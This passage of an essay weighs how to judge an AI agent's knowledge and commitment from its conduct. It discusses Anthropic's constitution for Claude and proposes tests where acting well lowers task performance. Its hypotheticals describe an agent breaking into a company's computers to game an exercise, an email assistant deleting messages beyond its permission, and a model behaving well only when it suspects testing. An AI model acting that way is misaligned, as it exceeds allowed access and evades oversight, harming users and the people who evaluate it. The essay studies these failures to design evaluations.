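A break-in like this would be better evidence about the agent's conduct than any number of answers about paintings. The agent didn't hold back, whatever it could have said about breaking into other people's computers. The break-in would also be an example of the old worry that a criterion can replace what it is meant to measure, as when a student burgles the examiner's office to see the marking scheme instead of learning the subject.

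But the break-in would not show what the agent knew. The agent might have mistaken the company's computers for part of the exercise. It might have been able to recognise a crime in conversation but not have applied that knowledge during the task. Or it might have registered that the attack was wrong and carried on. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Clearer boundaries would help with the first but do little about the last.

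Investigators could narrow the possibilities by describing the break-in to the same model in a fresh conversation and asking whether it was permissible. If the model condemned the break-in, the agent had that knowledge available, though this wouldn't show that the agent used it. The reasoning that agents write down as they work is closer to the event, but it may not be a complete or accurate record of what produced their actions.

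A smaller fault can be just as ambiguous. If an assistant with permission to read someone's email sometimes deletes messages too, it might be bad at working out what it's allowed to do, or it might know and ignore the limits when they get in the way. Either fault would be a good reason to delay its release, but only in the second case does the assistant know the limits and not care about them.

### Anthropic's wager on practical wisdom

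Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The document, which Anthropic uses in training, describes at length the character and conduct the company wants Claude to have. It generally favours good judgement over fixed rules and explains the reasons for what it asks. Anthropic hopes that a model that has learned the reasons will cope with situations that no rule covers, as a kind person would break a lunch appointment to help at a road accident.

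In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic backs up Claude's judgment with a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. It also asks Claude to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight, because training may have gone wrong in ways that neither Claude nor the company can detect. In Wiener's terms, these are closer to constraints than to preferences. Someone with practical wisdom would not usually need them, but the company can't yet tell whether Claude has it.

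The wager is that judgement will carry over to new cases better than rules do, and that training can produce commitment as well as discernment. A model's ability to explain the constitution is hardly evidence for either claim, since the model has been trained on the text.

Better evidence would come from tasks in which acting well means doing worse at the assigned goal. Suppose Claude is raising money for the mosquito-net charity, and a donor mentions that she is about to give away her rent. Claude has no rule about rent, and its instructions are to raise as much as possible. If it advises her to keep the money, that is slight evidence for the wager. The evidence would be stronger if Claude also accepted the same sum from a donor who could easily afford it, and if it behaved the same way when nothing suggested that anyone was testing it.

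The wager would look mistaken if Claude reasoned well in conversation but ignored the same considerations when carrying out a task, or if it behaved well only when it was obviously being tested. It would also look mistaken if rules worked better. A company could test this by training two otherwise similar models, one on a document that explains reasons and the other on a detailed code of rules, and giving both of them tasks that neither document covers. The model trained on rules might make more mistakes in unusual cases but be easier to predict, which would matter a great deal to a hospital.

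Even a clear success would not prove that a model is committed to human values, because it might behave well only while doing so served some other aim, as Ruth's nephew did.
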